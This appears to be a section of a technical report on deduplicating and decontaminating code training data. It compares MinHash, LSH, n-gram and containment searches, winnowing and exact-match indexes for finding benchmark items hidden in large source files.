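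LSHBloom extends the standard method by replacing each band's table with a Bloom filter, which makes the index smaller. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a key, the program computes several positions from it and sets the bits there to one. To look up a key, the program checks the bits at the same positions. If any bit is zero, the key was never added. If all are one, the key was probably added, but other keys may have set the same bits.

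LSHBloom's developers tested it on peS2o, a large collection of academic papers. It found duplicates as well as the standard method did, ran 270% faster, and used 0.6% of the disk space of the standard index. Its extra false positive rate was as low as 1 in 100,000. The developers project that it would need 54 times less space than the standard index for several billion documents.

These savings are very useful for deduplication, where the program only needs to know whether it has already seen a similar file. They are less useful to an auditor with a filter built from the corpus, because the filter doesn't record which file set a bit. A hit would mean that some file probably shares a band with the test item, but the auditor would need another pass through the corpus to read that file and check its similarity.

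### Copies in another language

Many builders divide the corpus before they look for duplicates. Tu and colleagues index each of 160 file extensions separately, and Hugging Face notes that The Stack v2 processed each programming language separately. This keeps the tables small and lets builders choose rules for each language. But files in separate partitions never share a bucket, so they can't become a candidate pair, however similar they are.

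The search therefore misses a Python solution that someone has translated into Java, and it also misses some exact copies. Most JavaScript is also valid TypeScript, so a programmer can save a `.js` file as `.ts` without changing a character. In Tu and colleagues' collection, these two files have a similarity of 1 but are never compared. A C function pasted into a `.cpp` file is never compared with the original either, nor is a Python solution pasted into a Markdown page.

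The Stack v3 removes this restriction by searching all languages together. That makes it possible to find unchanged text under a different extension, but it doesn't help much with real translations. Here is `mean` in Ruby, whose syntax is fairly close to Python's:

```ruby
def mean(xs)
  total = xs.sum
  return total / xs.length
end
```

With the tokenizer from the hand calculation and n = 3, the Ruby version has nine shingles and shares two of them with the Python original, so their similarity is 2/15, or 0.13. Even the 16 × 4 setting would make this pair a candidate only 0.5% of the time, and with 17 × 15 the chance is practically zero. A translated solution is easier to find if the programmer kept the problem statement as a comment, because the shared English text raises the similarity, but tools that strip comments before hashing lose that advantage.

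## How code corpora are deduplicated and decontaminated

Teams that build code datasets usually remove repeated files with MinHash, but they search for test items with simpler tools that look for exact runs of text. Tu and colleagues, for example, ran MinHash on more than six billion files. Before training models on the result, they searched separately for benchmark items, starting with exact matches of 13 consecutive tokens. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and technology. Its developers also used separate tools, MinHash to find duplicates and a program called Decon, which measures shared n-grams, to find test items.

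### Published deduplication settings

BigCode lowered its Jaccard cut-off from 0.85 to 0.7 when it switched from single tokens to five-token shingles. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, a study of repetition in version histories, notes that the new settings removed another 16–20% of files, even though longer shingles lower an edited copy's measured similarity to the original. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, kept these settings for The Stack v2, the main training data for the StarCoder2 models.

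Other builders remove exact copies first. In *Granite Code Models*, Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024) hashed each whole file and dropped files with identical hashes. They then grouped the remaining files into buckets using MinHash and LSH, and measured the Jaccard similarity of pairs within each bucket. In *aiXcoder-7B*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) followed a similar order with a higher cut-off.

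| Dataset or model | Shingle length | Hash values | Near-duplicates are files that | Files kept from each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Stack v2 | 5 tokens | 256 | have a similarity of 0.7 | One |
| Granite Code | Not given | Not given | have a similarity of 0.7 | One |
| aiXcoder-7B | Not given | 256 | have a similarity above 0.85 | Enough to represent every file in the group |
| UltraData-Code | 5 tokens | 255 | share one, two or three bands, depending on file extension | Half |

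The cut-off for aiXcoder-7B looks stricter than the one for Granite Code, but without the shingle lengths it's impossible to tell.

All four pipelines compare whole files. Chopra mentions that DeepSeek-Coder's developers deduplicated whole repositories instead. Repository-level deduplication can leave a file of exercise solutions in every project that contains it, if the rest of the projects' code differs enough.

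### Which copies stay

Lozhkov and colleagues keep the file whose repository has the most stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity) and forks, and break ties by latest commit date. According to Chopra, BigCode's public script instead keeps whichever file came first in its input, and datatrove, a data-processing library from Hugging Face, keeps an arbitrary one.

Jiang and colleagues shrink each group of linked files as far as they can while keeping a file similar to each one they discard. Suppose files A and C are each similar to B but not to each other. A program that keeps one file per group may keep only A, which leaves nothing similar to C. Under Jiang and colleagues' rule, the program could keep B alone, or both A and C, but not A alone.

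Tu and colleagues rank the files in each group by stars and then by when the repository was created, and keep the top half, rounded up.

Each of these rules keeps at least one file from every group, so none can be relied on to remove a leaked solution. They do reduce repeats, but by very different amounts. If 1,000 near-identical files are correctly grouped, the rule for The Stack v2 keeps one and the rule for UltraData-Code keeps 500.

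This difference probably matters for memorization. Chopra cites two studies in which models memorized text more often as the number of copies grew. In one, the rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, and in the other it rose faster than the number of copies. On the logarithmic estimate, cutting 1,000 copies to 500 removes only about a tenth of the increase between one copy and 1,000. Cutting to a single copy removes the whole increase, but the model has still seen the answer once.

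In many groups, only some of the files contain the leaked item, so whether it stays in the training data depends on which file the program keeps. Chopra studied this with SWE-bench, whose reference solutions are real bug fixes. Some newer training sets include every past version of each file, so a fix appears in the version where the maintainers merged it and usually in later ones. The median SWE-bench fix remained in 18 later versions of the files it changed.

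If a file has 30 versions similar enough to form one group, and a fix added in version 22 stayed in every later version, nine versions contain the fix. A program that keeps a version at random has a 30% chance of keeping the fix, while one that keeps the newest version is certain to keep it.

Keeping the newest version is otherwise the better choice. When Chopra ran BigCode's script on versions in an arbitrary order, it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files. Sorting the input so that the newest versions came first raised this to 94% with almost no overhead. But this sorting also makes SWE-bench answers more likely to stay in the corpus. Chopra recommends deduplicating in this order and removing benchmark fixes in a separate step that checks every version.

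The preference for starred repositories can have a similar effect in a corpus with one version of each project. SWE-bench draws its fixes from well-known projects such as Django. If an obscure project contains an old copy of a Django file that lacks the fix, the rule for The Stack v2 will usually discard that copy and keep Django's version.

### Searching for strings and n-grams

The simplest way to look for a test item is to check whether its text occurs anywhere in a training file. Lozhkov and colleagues removed every file that contained one of the following:

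- a solution or a docstring (the description at the top of a function) from HumanEval or MBPP
- a docstring from APPS
- a prompt from DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks
- a question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2: The Next Generation* describes a string search that ignores whitespace, unlike the one used for the first StarCoder model. `return total / len(xs)` therefore matches `return total/len(xs)`. Any other difference still prevents a match, so the search misses a copied solution if even one variable has been renamed.

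The choice of strings also leaves gaps, because a file with the solution to an APPS problem stays in the corpus if the programmer left out the problem statement. Lozhkov and colleagues also exempted Wikipedia, scientific papers, code documentation and a group of small datasets that they considered high-quality from the search. The documentation consists largely of programming blogs and tutorials, which probably contain worked answers to beginner exercises like those in MBPP. The small datasets include more than 13,000 solutions to contest problems.

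Still, this is more than some other developers describe. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues list a comparison with benchmarks among the steps for preparing their code data.

An n-gram search can find a partial copy. The program stores every run of n consecutive tokens from the benchmark in a table, then looks up every run of n tokens from each training file. In the strictest version, one match is enough to remove a file of any length, because the program doesn't divide the number of matches by the file's size. If HumanEval's 164 items averaged 100 tokens each, the table would hold about 14,400 runs of 13 tokens, which is small enough to keep in memory without signatures or bands.

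Searching for shorter n-grams finds copies with more changes, but also more coincidental matches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open language models, describes a compromise in which the program looks for any shared run of eight tokens and then extends each match token by token. Most of the matches the developers removed were nearly exact copies. They acknowledge that the search can't find paraphrased or translated items.

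The developers of these models searched their training data for 208 benchmarks, but removed matches for only the 18 they report results on. Anyone who tests the models on one of the other 190 can't assume the training data is free of it.

Items with fewer than n tokens need a special rule because they have no n-grams to look up. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026), which covers code search for a business-software platform, describes an audit that compares such short texts in full. The audit flagged 22.8% of the items in one test set, although none of that set's code had an exact copy in the training data. The 46 questions that matched exactly were all generic titles of at most 12 words, such as "Copy an array". Much of the remaining overlap came from standard code shared by many of the platform's programs.

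### What a 13-token match found in company code

Savenkov (2026) describes in unusual detail what an n-gram search removed from part of CIDR, a collection of private repositories from software companies. To prepare a fine-tuning experiment, Savenkov took 1,024 of the repositories, removed exact copies, and compared the remaining 404,720 files with the solutions to HumanEval and MBPP problems, including the Python originals and translations into PHP, JavaScript, TypeScript and Rust. Savenkov then removed any file that shared a run of 13 tokens with a solution.

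The search removed 907 files, or 0.22%. These files matched only ten benchmark tasks, and one task accounted for 380 of the files. That task was the PHP translation of an MBPP problem, and its solution uses a common way of splitting a list. The Python versions of HumanEval and MBPP together accounted for only 57 files.

It's easy to see how this happens. A PHP programmer who wants to split a list at position n might write

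```php
return array(array_slice($list, 0, $n), array_slice($list, $n));
```

This line has 20 tokens if punctuation counts, enough for eight different runs of 13 tokens. Two programmers who have never heard of MBPP could easily write it with the same variable names.

Savenkov concludes that most of the removed files were not copies of benchmark solutions. The conclusion rests on how generic the matching code was, and not on tracing where each file came from, but the source of the data makes it plausible. The companies had not published this code, and the reviewers who selected repositories were supposed to reject coursework, interview assignments and tutorials. Genuine copies of test items should be rare in such a collection, so the audit gives a rough idea of how often a 13-token search raises a false alarm. At the same rate, a corpus of a billion files would produce more than two million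 matches. (The true rate would depend on the mix of languages, and PHP is heavily represented in CIDR.)

*QVAC Genesis III* also reports false matches. Its developers read 190 documents that the program had matched with SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, and found that every match was false. They found test items in only 17 documents in the whole collection.

Savenkov removed all 907 files anyway, which is sensible when building a corpus because they were only 0.22% of the files. For an auditor, reporting 907 leaked files would be a serious error if most of the matches were coincidences. A search that is good enough for decontamination can therefore be far too imprecise for measuring leakage unless someone checks the matches.

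### Does anyone decontaminate with MinHash?

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) surveys the decontamination procedures that developers of well-known models have disclosed. All of them compare wording, so they miss nearly all training items that set the same task in other words. Where n-grams were used, their lengths ranged from 10 to 20. None of the developers reported using MinHash for decontamination.

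The survey can only cover what developers publish, and some may use MinHash without mentioning it. A published procedure also doesn't guarantee clean data. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, had described their decontamination in detail, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in its reinforcement-learning data. The developers have since corrected the error.

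*Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes an open-weight model for coding and agentic work, released in November 2026. When preparing tasks for the later stages of training, the developers used MinHash and LSH to look for near-duplicates, including those of evaluation samples. They used seven-character shingles and checked the matches exactly. If either sample in a pair belonged to an evaluation, they lowered the similarity cut-off to 0.80, accepting more false matches to miss fewer copies.

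MinHash is better suited to comparing training tasks with test tasks than to searching large source files for test items. Training and test tasks are often of similar length, so a copied task can have a high Jaccard similarity.

The short shingles also help. In a hypothetical task of 200 five-letter words with no repeated shingles, it takes five scattered replacements with words of the same length to bring the similarity below 0.80 when the shingles are five tokens long. With seven-character shingles, it takes 13 replacements.

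## A short test item inside a long file

A copied test item usually shares its file with other code. The other code lowers the Jaccard similarity, even if nobody has changed a character of the copy. Two sets can't share more shingles than the smaller one has, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

J(A, B) ≤ min(|A|, |B|) / max(|A|, |B|)

If someone pastes a solution with 80 shingles into a file, and the file then has 800 shingles in total, the two share all 80 and their Jaccard similarity J is 80/800, or 0.1. Using more hash functions doesn't help, because that only reduces estimation error, and the true similarity is 0.1.

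For J to reach 0.7, the file can have at most 80/0.7 shingles, or 114, so only 34 can come from anything other than the test item. The MIT licence, which many programmers paste into a comment at the top of their files, has about 170 words. If the tool keeps comments, the licence alone lowers J to about 0.3.

The last two columns of this table give the chance that LSH makes the file and the 80-shingle solution a candidate pair, for two of the settings discussed earlier:

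| Shingles in the file | J | 16 bands of 4 | 17 bands of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.80 | 99.98% | 46% |
| 114 | 0.70 | 98.8% | 8% |
| 160 | 0.50 | 64% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 0.20 | 2.5% | practically 0 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.16% | practically 0 |

Whole-file MinHash can therefore find a function-sized item only if the item makes up most of its file. This is true of some leaks, such as a repository of exercise answers with one answer per file. If fifty answers are in one file, the search will miss them all. An audit that finds no matches shows, at most, that no file consists mainly of a test item.

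### Cutting files into smaller pieces

One remedy is to compare the item with parts of files. To build their documentation dataset, Karaman and Akarsu extracted every function with Tree-sitter, a parser that handles many programming languages, then ran MinHash on the functions. If the 80-shingle solution is a single function, an exact copy has J = 1 under this method, regardless of the surrounding code. Comparing functions suits HumanEval, where each item asks for one function.

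The index grows with the number of pieces. If Tu and colleagues' Python files averaged ten functions each, the 290 GB index worked out earlier would become 2.9 TB.

Function-level search still misses solutions that aren't functions. Most APPS test problems call for a whole program, which a contestant may write as a plain script. If a solution uses several helper functions, the search compares each helper separately with the whole item, and each comparison runs into the size limit. A solution pasted into the middle of a longer function has the same problem. Karaman and Akarsu also discarded very small functions before looking for duplicates, which is reasonable for a documentation dataset but would exclude many of the easier test items from an audit.

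Overlapping windows avoid the need for a parser. If windows are 80 shingles long, like the test item, and a new one starts every 20 shingles, some window starts within 10 shingles of where the copy starts. That window and the item share at least 70 shingles out of at most 90 in total, so J is at least 0.78 (if no shingle repeats). An 800-shingle file has 37 such windows. Starting a window every 40 shingles reduces this to 19, but J can then be as low as 0.6.

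The windows also have to be about as long as the item. Even a perfectly placed window can reach J = 0.7 only if its length is between 0.7 and 1.43 times the item's, so covering items of 40 to 400 shingles takes at least four sets of windows. Storing 37 signatures at 2,040 bytes each takes 75 KB, for a file that might itself be 5 KB. It makes more sense to index the benchmark, look up each window as the program reads the corpus, and then discard the window.

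### Searching every passage at once

*Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation* (Peng, Wang and Deng, 2023) describes a MinHash index that covers every possible window. It can find a near-duplicate passage of at least t tokens that starts and ends anywhere in a text.

A text of 1,000 tokens contains 452,676 passages of 50 tokens or more, but most of them have the same minimum hash value as their neighbours. The program finds the token with the smallest hash value in the text. Every passage that includes this token has that value as its minimum, so one record covers them all. The program then splits the text at that token and does the same on each side, stopping when a piece has fewer than t tokens. For a text of n distinct tokens, Peng and colleagues prove that the expected number of records for each hash function is

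2(n + 1)/(t + 1) − 1

With n = 1,000 and t = 50, that is about 38 records in place of 452,676 minimums.

To look up a test item, the program computes the item's minimums, retrieves the records with the same values, and finds the passages that enough of these records cover. With 32 hash functions and a similarity threshold of 0.8, a passage must match at least 26 of the item's minimums.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, an 825 GB text collection used to train open language models. With t = 100, the index took up about 100 GB for each hash function, so with 32 functions it would be about four times the size of the collection. Indexing shorter passages takes more space. On a smaller collection, lowering t from 100 to 25 produced 3.4 times as many records.

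The method can't find items with fewer than t tokens. It also treats each passage as a set of single tokens and ignores their order, which gave BigCode far too many false positives on code. An auditor could probably fix this by giving the program five-token shingles instead of single tokens, since the method only needs a sequence of things to hash.

### Containment instead of Jaccard similarity

Broder's other measure, containment, doesn't penalise long files. The containment of an item A in a file B is the share of the item's shingles that the file also has:

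C(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A|

For the 80-shingle solution, C is 80/80, or 1, whether the file has 100 shingles or 100,000.

Simply lowering the Jaccard cut-off to 0.1 doesn't have the same effect. An unrelated file of 80 shingles that happens to share 15 of them with the item has a similarity of 15/145, also about 0.1. The sizes of the two sets tell these cases apart. Zhu, Nargesian and colleagues (2016), in *LSH Ensemble*, give a conversion that can be written as

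C = J(|A| + |B|) / (|A|(1 + J))

This gives 1 for the copy in the 800-shingle file and 0.19 for the unrelated file.

The conversion also magnifies errors in J. With 255 hash values, the standard error of the containment estimate is about 0.17 for the 800-shingle file. For an 8,000-shingle file it is about 0.6, which makes the estimate useless. Ordinary banding would also rarely select either file for comparison.

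Shrivastava and Li (2014), in *Asymmetric Minwise Hashing*, deal with the second problem by padding. Before hashing, the program adds dummy elements to each file's set until every set is as large as the largest one, which has M elements. It leaves the query alone. The similarity between the query and a padded file is then

J′ = |A ∩ B| / (M + |A| − |A ∩ B|)

This depends on the file only through the number of shared shingles, so files rank in order of containment.

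Padding lowers the scores of short files to match those of long ones. If M is 800, a full copy of the 80-shingle solution scores 0.1 in any file, including the 100-shingle file where it used to score 0.8. If the longest file has 100,000 shingles, a full copy scores 0.0008. Even a program that compared 256 hash values and accepted a pair on a single match would have only a 19% chance of finding that copy.

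Shrivastava and Li tested their method on three text collections and a set of images. At the same recall, it left fewer candidates to examine than plain MinHash on all four, although the gain was very small for the images, whose sets were similar in size. Zhu and colleagues got much worse results with it on columns from Canadian government tables, where a few sets were enormous. For containment thresholds up to 0.7, about 80% of queries returned nothing. Source files also vary enormously in length, so a code auditor should expect results closer to those of Zhu and colleagues, unless the audit handles very long files separately.

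LSH Ensemble, Zhu and colleagues' method, sorts the sets by size and divides them into partitions, each with its own MinHash index. For each partition, the program converts the containment threshold into a Jaccard threshold, using the partition's largest set size so that the conversion can't exclude a true match. With an 80-shingle item and a containment threshold of 0.7, the Jaccard threshold is 0.30 in a partition of files with up to 160 shingles and 0.07 in one with up to 800. The program then chooses the number and length of the bands to suit each partition's Jaccard threshold.

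On 263 million table columns spread over five machines, an index with 32 partitions answered a query in 3.1 seconds on average, compared with 45 seconds for a single MinHash index. Some of that gain came from searching the partitions in parallel. Each index took less than two hours to build. Recall fell by about 0.02 each time the number of partitions doubled.

Very long files are still hard to screen. If a file of 8,000 shingles contains a full copy of the solution, J is only 0.01. A program that accepts a single match among 256 values finds such a file 92% of the time, but it also flags 40% of the files of that length that share only 16 of the item's 80 shingles, and someone then has to check them all.

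An auditor who can read the whole corpus can check one benchmark without either index. The n-gram table described earlier is enough if the program counts how many of an item's shingles each file contains instead of stopping at the first match. This gives the exact containment in one pass over the corpus. An index is worth building when new benchmarks keep arriving and rereading the corpus for each one takes too long.

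Containment does not depend on where in the file the matches are. A very long file may contain most of an item's shingles scattered across hundreds of functions, none of which resembles the item. Requiring the matches to be close together removes most of these false positives.

### Winnowing

Plagiarism detectors have long had to find a short copied passage in a longer program. *Winnowing*, by Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, describes the method behind MOSS, a widely used detector for programming assignments. MOSS strips out spacing and comments, hashes every run of k characters, and slides a window over the list of hashes. It keeps the smallest hash in each window as a fingerprint. If the hashes are 9, 4, 7, 2, 8, 6, 5, 3 and the window covers four of them, the first four windows all have 2 as their minimum and the last has 3, so MOSS keeps 2 and 3.

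MinHash keeps a fixed number of values per file, however long the file is, whereas winnowing keeps the minimum hash from every window of consecutive hashes. If two files share a passage long enough to fill a window, winnowing keeps the same hash from both, even if the passage is a small part of either file. With k = 5 and a window of four hashes, eight matching characters are enough. Because winnowing keeps hashes from every part of a file, its index grows with the total length of the corpus.

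In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured how well Winnowing finds the source of code fragments of different lengths. They cut fragments from code in The Stack v2, applied random renaming to half of them, and searched 100,000 snippets for the source of each. A search scored 1 if the right snippet came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Winnowing's average score was 0.20 for fragments of 7 tokens, 0.68 for 30, 0.84 for 60 and 0.98 for 480.

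These scores may understate how well winnowing handles short fragments. The program ranked its results by the Jaccard similarity of the fingerprints, which again favours short snippets, and a 30-token fragment made up only 18% of its source on average. However, every fragment's source was in the collection, so the test doesn't show how often winnowing would report a source for code that had none there.

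Search time grew almost in proportion to the number of snippets. To limit search time, Gurioli and colleagues ignored fingerprints that occurred in more than 0.5% of snippets. With this cut-off, the source was among the top 100 results for 81% of fragments. A cut-off of 0.1% made the search much faster but lowered that share to 34%, while 2% raised it to 91% and more than doubled the search time. Many of the fingerprints in a short, simple function are common, so an auditor who drops common fingerprints to save time may have few left to search for.

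### Exact search over a whole corpus

The length of the surrounding file doesn't affect a search for an exact string, but searching tens of terabytes quickly is difficult. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an index adapted from bioinformatics. The index starts from a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. All occurrences of a string are therefore next to each other in the list, and the program can find them without reading the corpus. To save space, Infini-gram mini stores only every 32nd entry, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which it can work out the others.

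The index is 44% of the size of the corpus, while an earlier one based on a full suffix array was six times the size of the corpus. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 TB in the equivalent of 50 days on one machine.

To test a benchmark, they cut each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and looked up every piece. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its pieces occurred somewhere in the corpus. This resembles containment measured against the whole corpus, so the pieces don't have to come from the same document.

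In four corpora (the Pile, a 17 TB web collection, and two web crawls from early 2025), the search found at most one of HumanEval's 164 questions, seven of 500 from MBPP, one of 500 from SWE-bench, and none from LiveCodeBench. But it covered only questions, so it would miss a solution pasted without its problem statement. Most of the text also came from web pages rather than code repositories, so these low rates are weak evidence about a corpus of GitHub files.

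Exact search also fails easily when the text has been edited. Gurioli and colleagues tested OLMoTrace, another exact-search tool, on 60-token fragments with some names changed, and it scored only 44%.

Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System* repeats the test on newer crawls. For GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the dirty rate was 0.7% in one crawl, 74.2% in the next and 7.3% in the one after. The most likely explanation is that the middle crawl included a copy of most of the test set, perhaps on only a few long pages. Whole-file MinHash would miss every question on such a page if it compared them with the page one at a time.

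### Items too short to identify

All these remedies make it easier for a short text to match part of a long one, even when nobody copied it. For example, Xu and colleagues searched for the test question "Where do you buy vegetables?" and found it on a web page among unrelated sentences. False matches like this made up 1% to 3% of the dirty questions, depending on the corpus.

Short pieces of code have the same problem. With the tokenizer from the hand calculation, a file that contains `return [x - 1 for x in l]` has every five-token shingle of the HumanEval solution `return [x + 1 for x in l]`. The containment score is therefore 1, although that line is incorrect for the HumanEval problem.

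The code-search audit in *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* shows how much length matters. The benchmark has two parts. One consists of long questions from a forum, and the other of short titles from a catalogue of code snippets:

| | Forum questions | Catalogue titles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Items | 2,883 | 530 |
| Question also in the training data | 0.03% | 8.68% |
| Code shares a 13-token run with the training data | 6.24% | 16.23% |
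| Flagged for either reason | 6.28% | 22.83% |

A language model had written the training questions from public code, without using the forum or the catalogue, so the titles that also appeared in the catalogue almost certainly matched by coincidence.

Besides boilerplate, the length of the catalogue snippets probably contributed to their code matches, because a single shared run was enough to flag an item and longer code has more runs. When the developers removed every flagged item and scored their search model again, its score went from 0.599 to 0.601 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the flagged items had not been inflating it.

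A minimum length avoids most of these false matches. Peng and colleagues set one for this reason and never went below 25 tokens in their tests. In an audit, however, a minimum leaves some test items unsearched, and the auditor should report them as unchecked, not as clean.

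## Reformatted, renamed and partly edited copies

Even in a file of its own, a copied test item can fall below the similarity cut-off if someone has changed a few tokens. A token in the middle of a file belongs to n shingles, so replacing it removes n shingles from the set and adds n new ones. If a file has N distinct shingles and someone replaces m tokens, the two versions share N − nm shingles and have N + nm between them:

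J = (N − nm) / (N + nm)

A file with 100 five-token shingles has 104 tokens. Replacing three tokens lowers the Jaccard similarity J to 85/115, or 0.74, and replacing four lowers it to 80/120, or 0.67. Changing less than 4% of the tokens is therefore enough to take a copy below 0.7. In a file with 100 two-token shingles, five replacements leave J at 90/110, or 0.82.

The formula assumes that no shingle occurs twice and that the replaced tokens are at least n apart and not too near either end of the text. Edits close together lower J less because they change many of the same shingles. Replacing k tokens in a row changes n + k − 1 shingles. With five-token shingles, rewriting one eight-token line changes 12 shingles and leaves J at 0.79, while eight scattered replacements change 40 and leave it at 0.43.

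The formula also makes cut-offs for different shingle lengths comparable. Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024) deduplicated the text collection in *Zyda* with 13-word shingles, once at a cut-off of 0.4 and once at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues chose two-token shingles and a cut-off of 0.7 for their audit after small trials. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a containment check that removed any pretraining document with at least 30% of an evaluation item's distinct 13-token shingles.

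| Setting | Shingle length | Match requires | Scattered replacements allowed per 100 shingles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2 tokens | J of 0.7 | 8 |
| Beam, pretraining data | 13 tokens | Containment of 0.3 | 5 |
| The Stack v2 | 5 tokens | J of 0.7 | 3 |
| Zyda, looser version | 13 words | J of 0.4 | 3 |
| Zyda, stricter version | 13 words | J of 0.8 | 0 |

With 13-word shingles, a cut-off of 0.4 allows no more edits than 0.7 does with five-token shingles. This fits what Tokpanov and colleagues saw when they read a sample of the matches. Most pairs looked very similar at 0.8, and the team started finding the same research paper formatted in two different ways only at 0.4.

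Shorter shingles tolerate more edits, but they can also flag too much text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model that screens prompts for attacks, reports that an early decontamination rule based on four-character shingles removed 92–96% of the candidate training rows. The developers then switched to three-word shingles.

The last column of the table also assumes that LSH selects the pair for comparison. With 17 bands of 15 values and five-token shingles, a copy with one replaced token has a 99% chance of sharing a band with the original. The chance falls to 58% with two replacements, 17% with three and 4% with four. Tu and colleagues require three shared bands for Python, which lowers the chance to 77% with one replacement and 5% with two.

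Edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, is much less sensitive to small edits than J. Four replacements in 104 tokens leave two texts 96% similar by this measure, although J is only 0.67. Beam's developers used edit distance to check candidate pairs when they deduplicated their pretraining data, but such a check misses any copy that MinHash didn't select as a candidate.

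### Layout and comments

Real edits are rarely single replaced tokens. The four clones of `sum_positive` from the start of the report are more typical, and this is how similar each is to the original if the tokenizer keeps only words and numbers:

| Clone | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1: new spacing and a comment | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Type 2: new names and constants | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0 |
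| Type 3: changed statements | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Type 4: different code | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0 |

(The function is very short, so each change costs more than it would in a longer one.)

The tokenizer discards spacing, as does the script in *Large-scale Near-deduplication Behind BigCode*, so the new spacing in the type 1 clone has no effect. But the words of a comment remain, and a four-word comment lowers J to 0.44. The same comment in the middle of a function with 100 shingles would lower J only to 0.89.

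Layout matters much more when the shingles are runs of characters, like the seven-character ones that Beam's developers used for post-training tasks. Suppose each line of a Python function has 30 characters, including the line break and four spaces of indentation. Re-indenting the function with two spaces removes six of each line's 30 shingles and adds four, so J is about 24/34, or 0.71. That is below the 0.80 Beam's developers require for a match with an evaluation item, unless the tool removes the extra spaces first.

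Whole-file hashes are the most fragile. *CMASS* (2026), a test suite for search agents built on a large web collection, lists the collection's biggest groups of exact duplicates. Two of the groups contain the same visible text and differ by a single byte of whitespace. Karaman and Akarsu avoid this by removing comments and collapsing repeated whitespace into a single space before they hash a function, but `total = 0` and `total=0` would still get different hashes.

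### Renamed variables

The type 2 clone matches the original's structure line for line, but it scores lower than the type 4 clone at n = 1 and n = 2, and at n = 5 it shares no shingles with the original. Renaming a variable changes every shingle that contains it. If a variable appears ten times, well spread out, in a file with 100 five-token shingles, renaming it has the same effect as ten separate token replacements and lowers J to 0.33.

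In the hand calculation, adding a guard against empty lists to the short function `mean` left J at 0.5 with three-token shingles. Renaming `xs` to `numbers` in the original function leaves only one of its eight shingles intact, and J falls to 1/15, or about 0.07. Most code editors can rename a variable with a single command. This weakness matters a lot for an audit because a student who wants a copied solution to look original will probably change the names first.

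Some detectors are even more sensitive to names. Allamanis followed SourcererCC in comparing only identifiers and literals (numbers and strings written into the code). Two files counted as duplicates if their sets of these tokens had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, and at least 0.7 when repeats were counted. Layout, comments and the order of statements therefore make no difference. But the original `sum_positive` and its type 2 clone have 11 different identifiers and literals between them and share only `max`, so their Jaccard similarity is 0.09. Allamanis read 200 of the flagged pairs and found no false matches, which indicates good precision but doesn't show how many renamed copies the detector missed.

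### Added and moved statements

Inserting a block of k tokens in one place breaks only the n − 1 shingles that spanned the insertion point and adds n + k − 1 new ones. For a file with 100 five-token shingles, inserting a ten-token logging statement lowers J to 96/114, or 0.84. Inserting 30 tokens in one place lowers it to 96/134, or 0.72. Inserting 30 tokens as three-token `print` calls in ten separate places lowers it to 60/170, or 0.35.

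Moving a statement breaks the sequence in three places: before and after its old position, and at its new one. With five-token shingles, this changes up to 12 shingles and lowers J to about 0.79. A second move lowers it to 0.61. With two-token shingles, each move changes only three shingles, so J is still 0.89 after two moves. Reordering does not affect a tool that compares sets of single tokens.

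Translating code to another language combines all of these changes, since a programmer has to replace keywords and library calls and usually adds or removes statements. The Ruby version of `mean` had a similarity of 0.13 to the Python original, though the languages look alike. Beam's developers list translations and paraphrases among the copies their Jaccard check can miss.

### Normalizing code before hashing

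An auditor can undo some of these changes by normalizing the code, which means rewriting every file in a standard form before making shingles:

- Removing comments and spacing makes type 1 clones identical.
- Running a formatter, a program that lays out code in one fixed style, also removes differences in layout. It usually leaves comments in place.
- Replacing names and constants with placeholders makes type 2 clones identical as well.
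- Hashing syntax trees can also recover part of a type 3 clone.

To detect partly edited copies, a program can parse the code into a tree in which each function contains its statements and each statement contains its expressions. It gives every node a hash computed from the node's kind and the hashes of the nodes inside it. Adding a statement changes the hash of everything that contains it, up to the whole function, but the other statements keep their hashes. If the program then uses the set of node hashes in place of shingles, adding or moving one statement has only a small effect. Leaving names and constants out of the hashes makes the result insensitive to renaming too.

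None of these steps recovers a type 4 clone. Building a syntax tree also requires code that the parser can read. When Allamanis ran a duplicate detector on a collection of 150,000 JavaScript files, the parser failed on about a quarter of them.

Removing names also removes most of what distinguishes one short function from another. This function builds the path to a user's photo folder:

```python
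def photo_path(user):
    folder = home(user)
    return folder / name(user)
```

In Python, `/` can join the parts of a file path. After placeholders replace the names, this function is identical to `mean`. Numbering the placeholders, so that the first name becomes `N1` and the second `N2`, doesn't distinguish the two functions either, because both reuse their names in the same pattern. They are type 2 clones by the standard definition, even though neither was copied from the other.

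Placeholders also raise the similarity between `mean` and its Ruby translation from 0.13 to 0.83 at n = 3. The higher score is weak evidence of copying, because the normalized Python function has only five distinct shingles, such as a placeholder followed by `return` and another placeholder, and a huge number of short functions contain all five.

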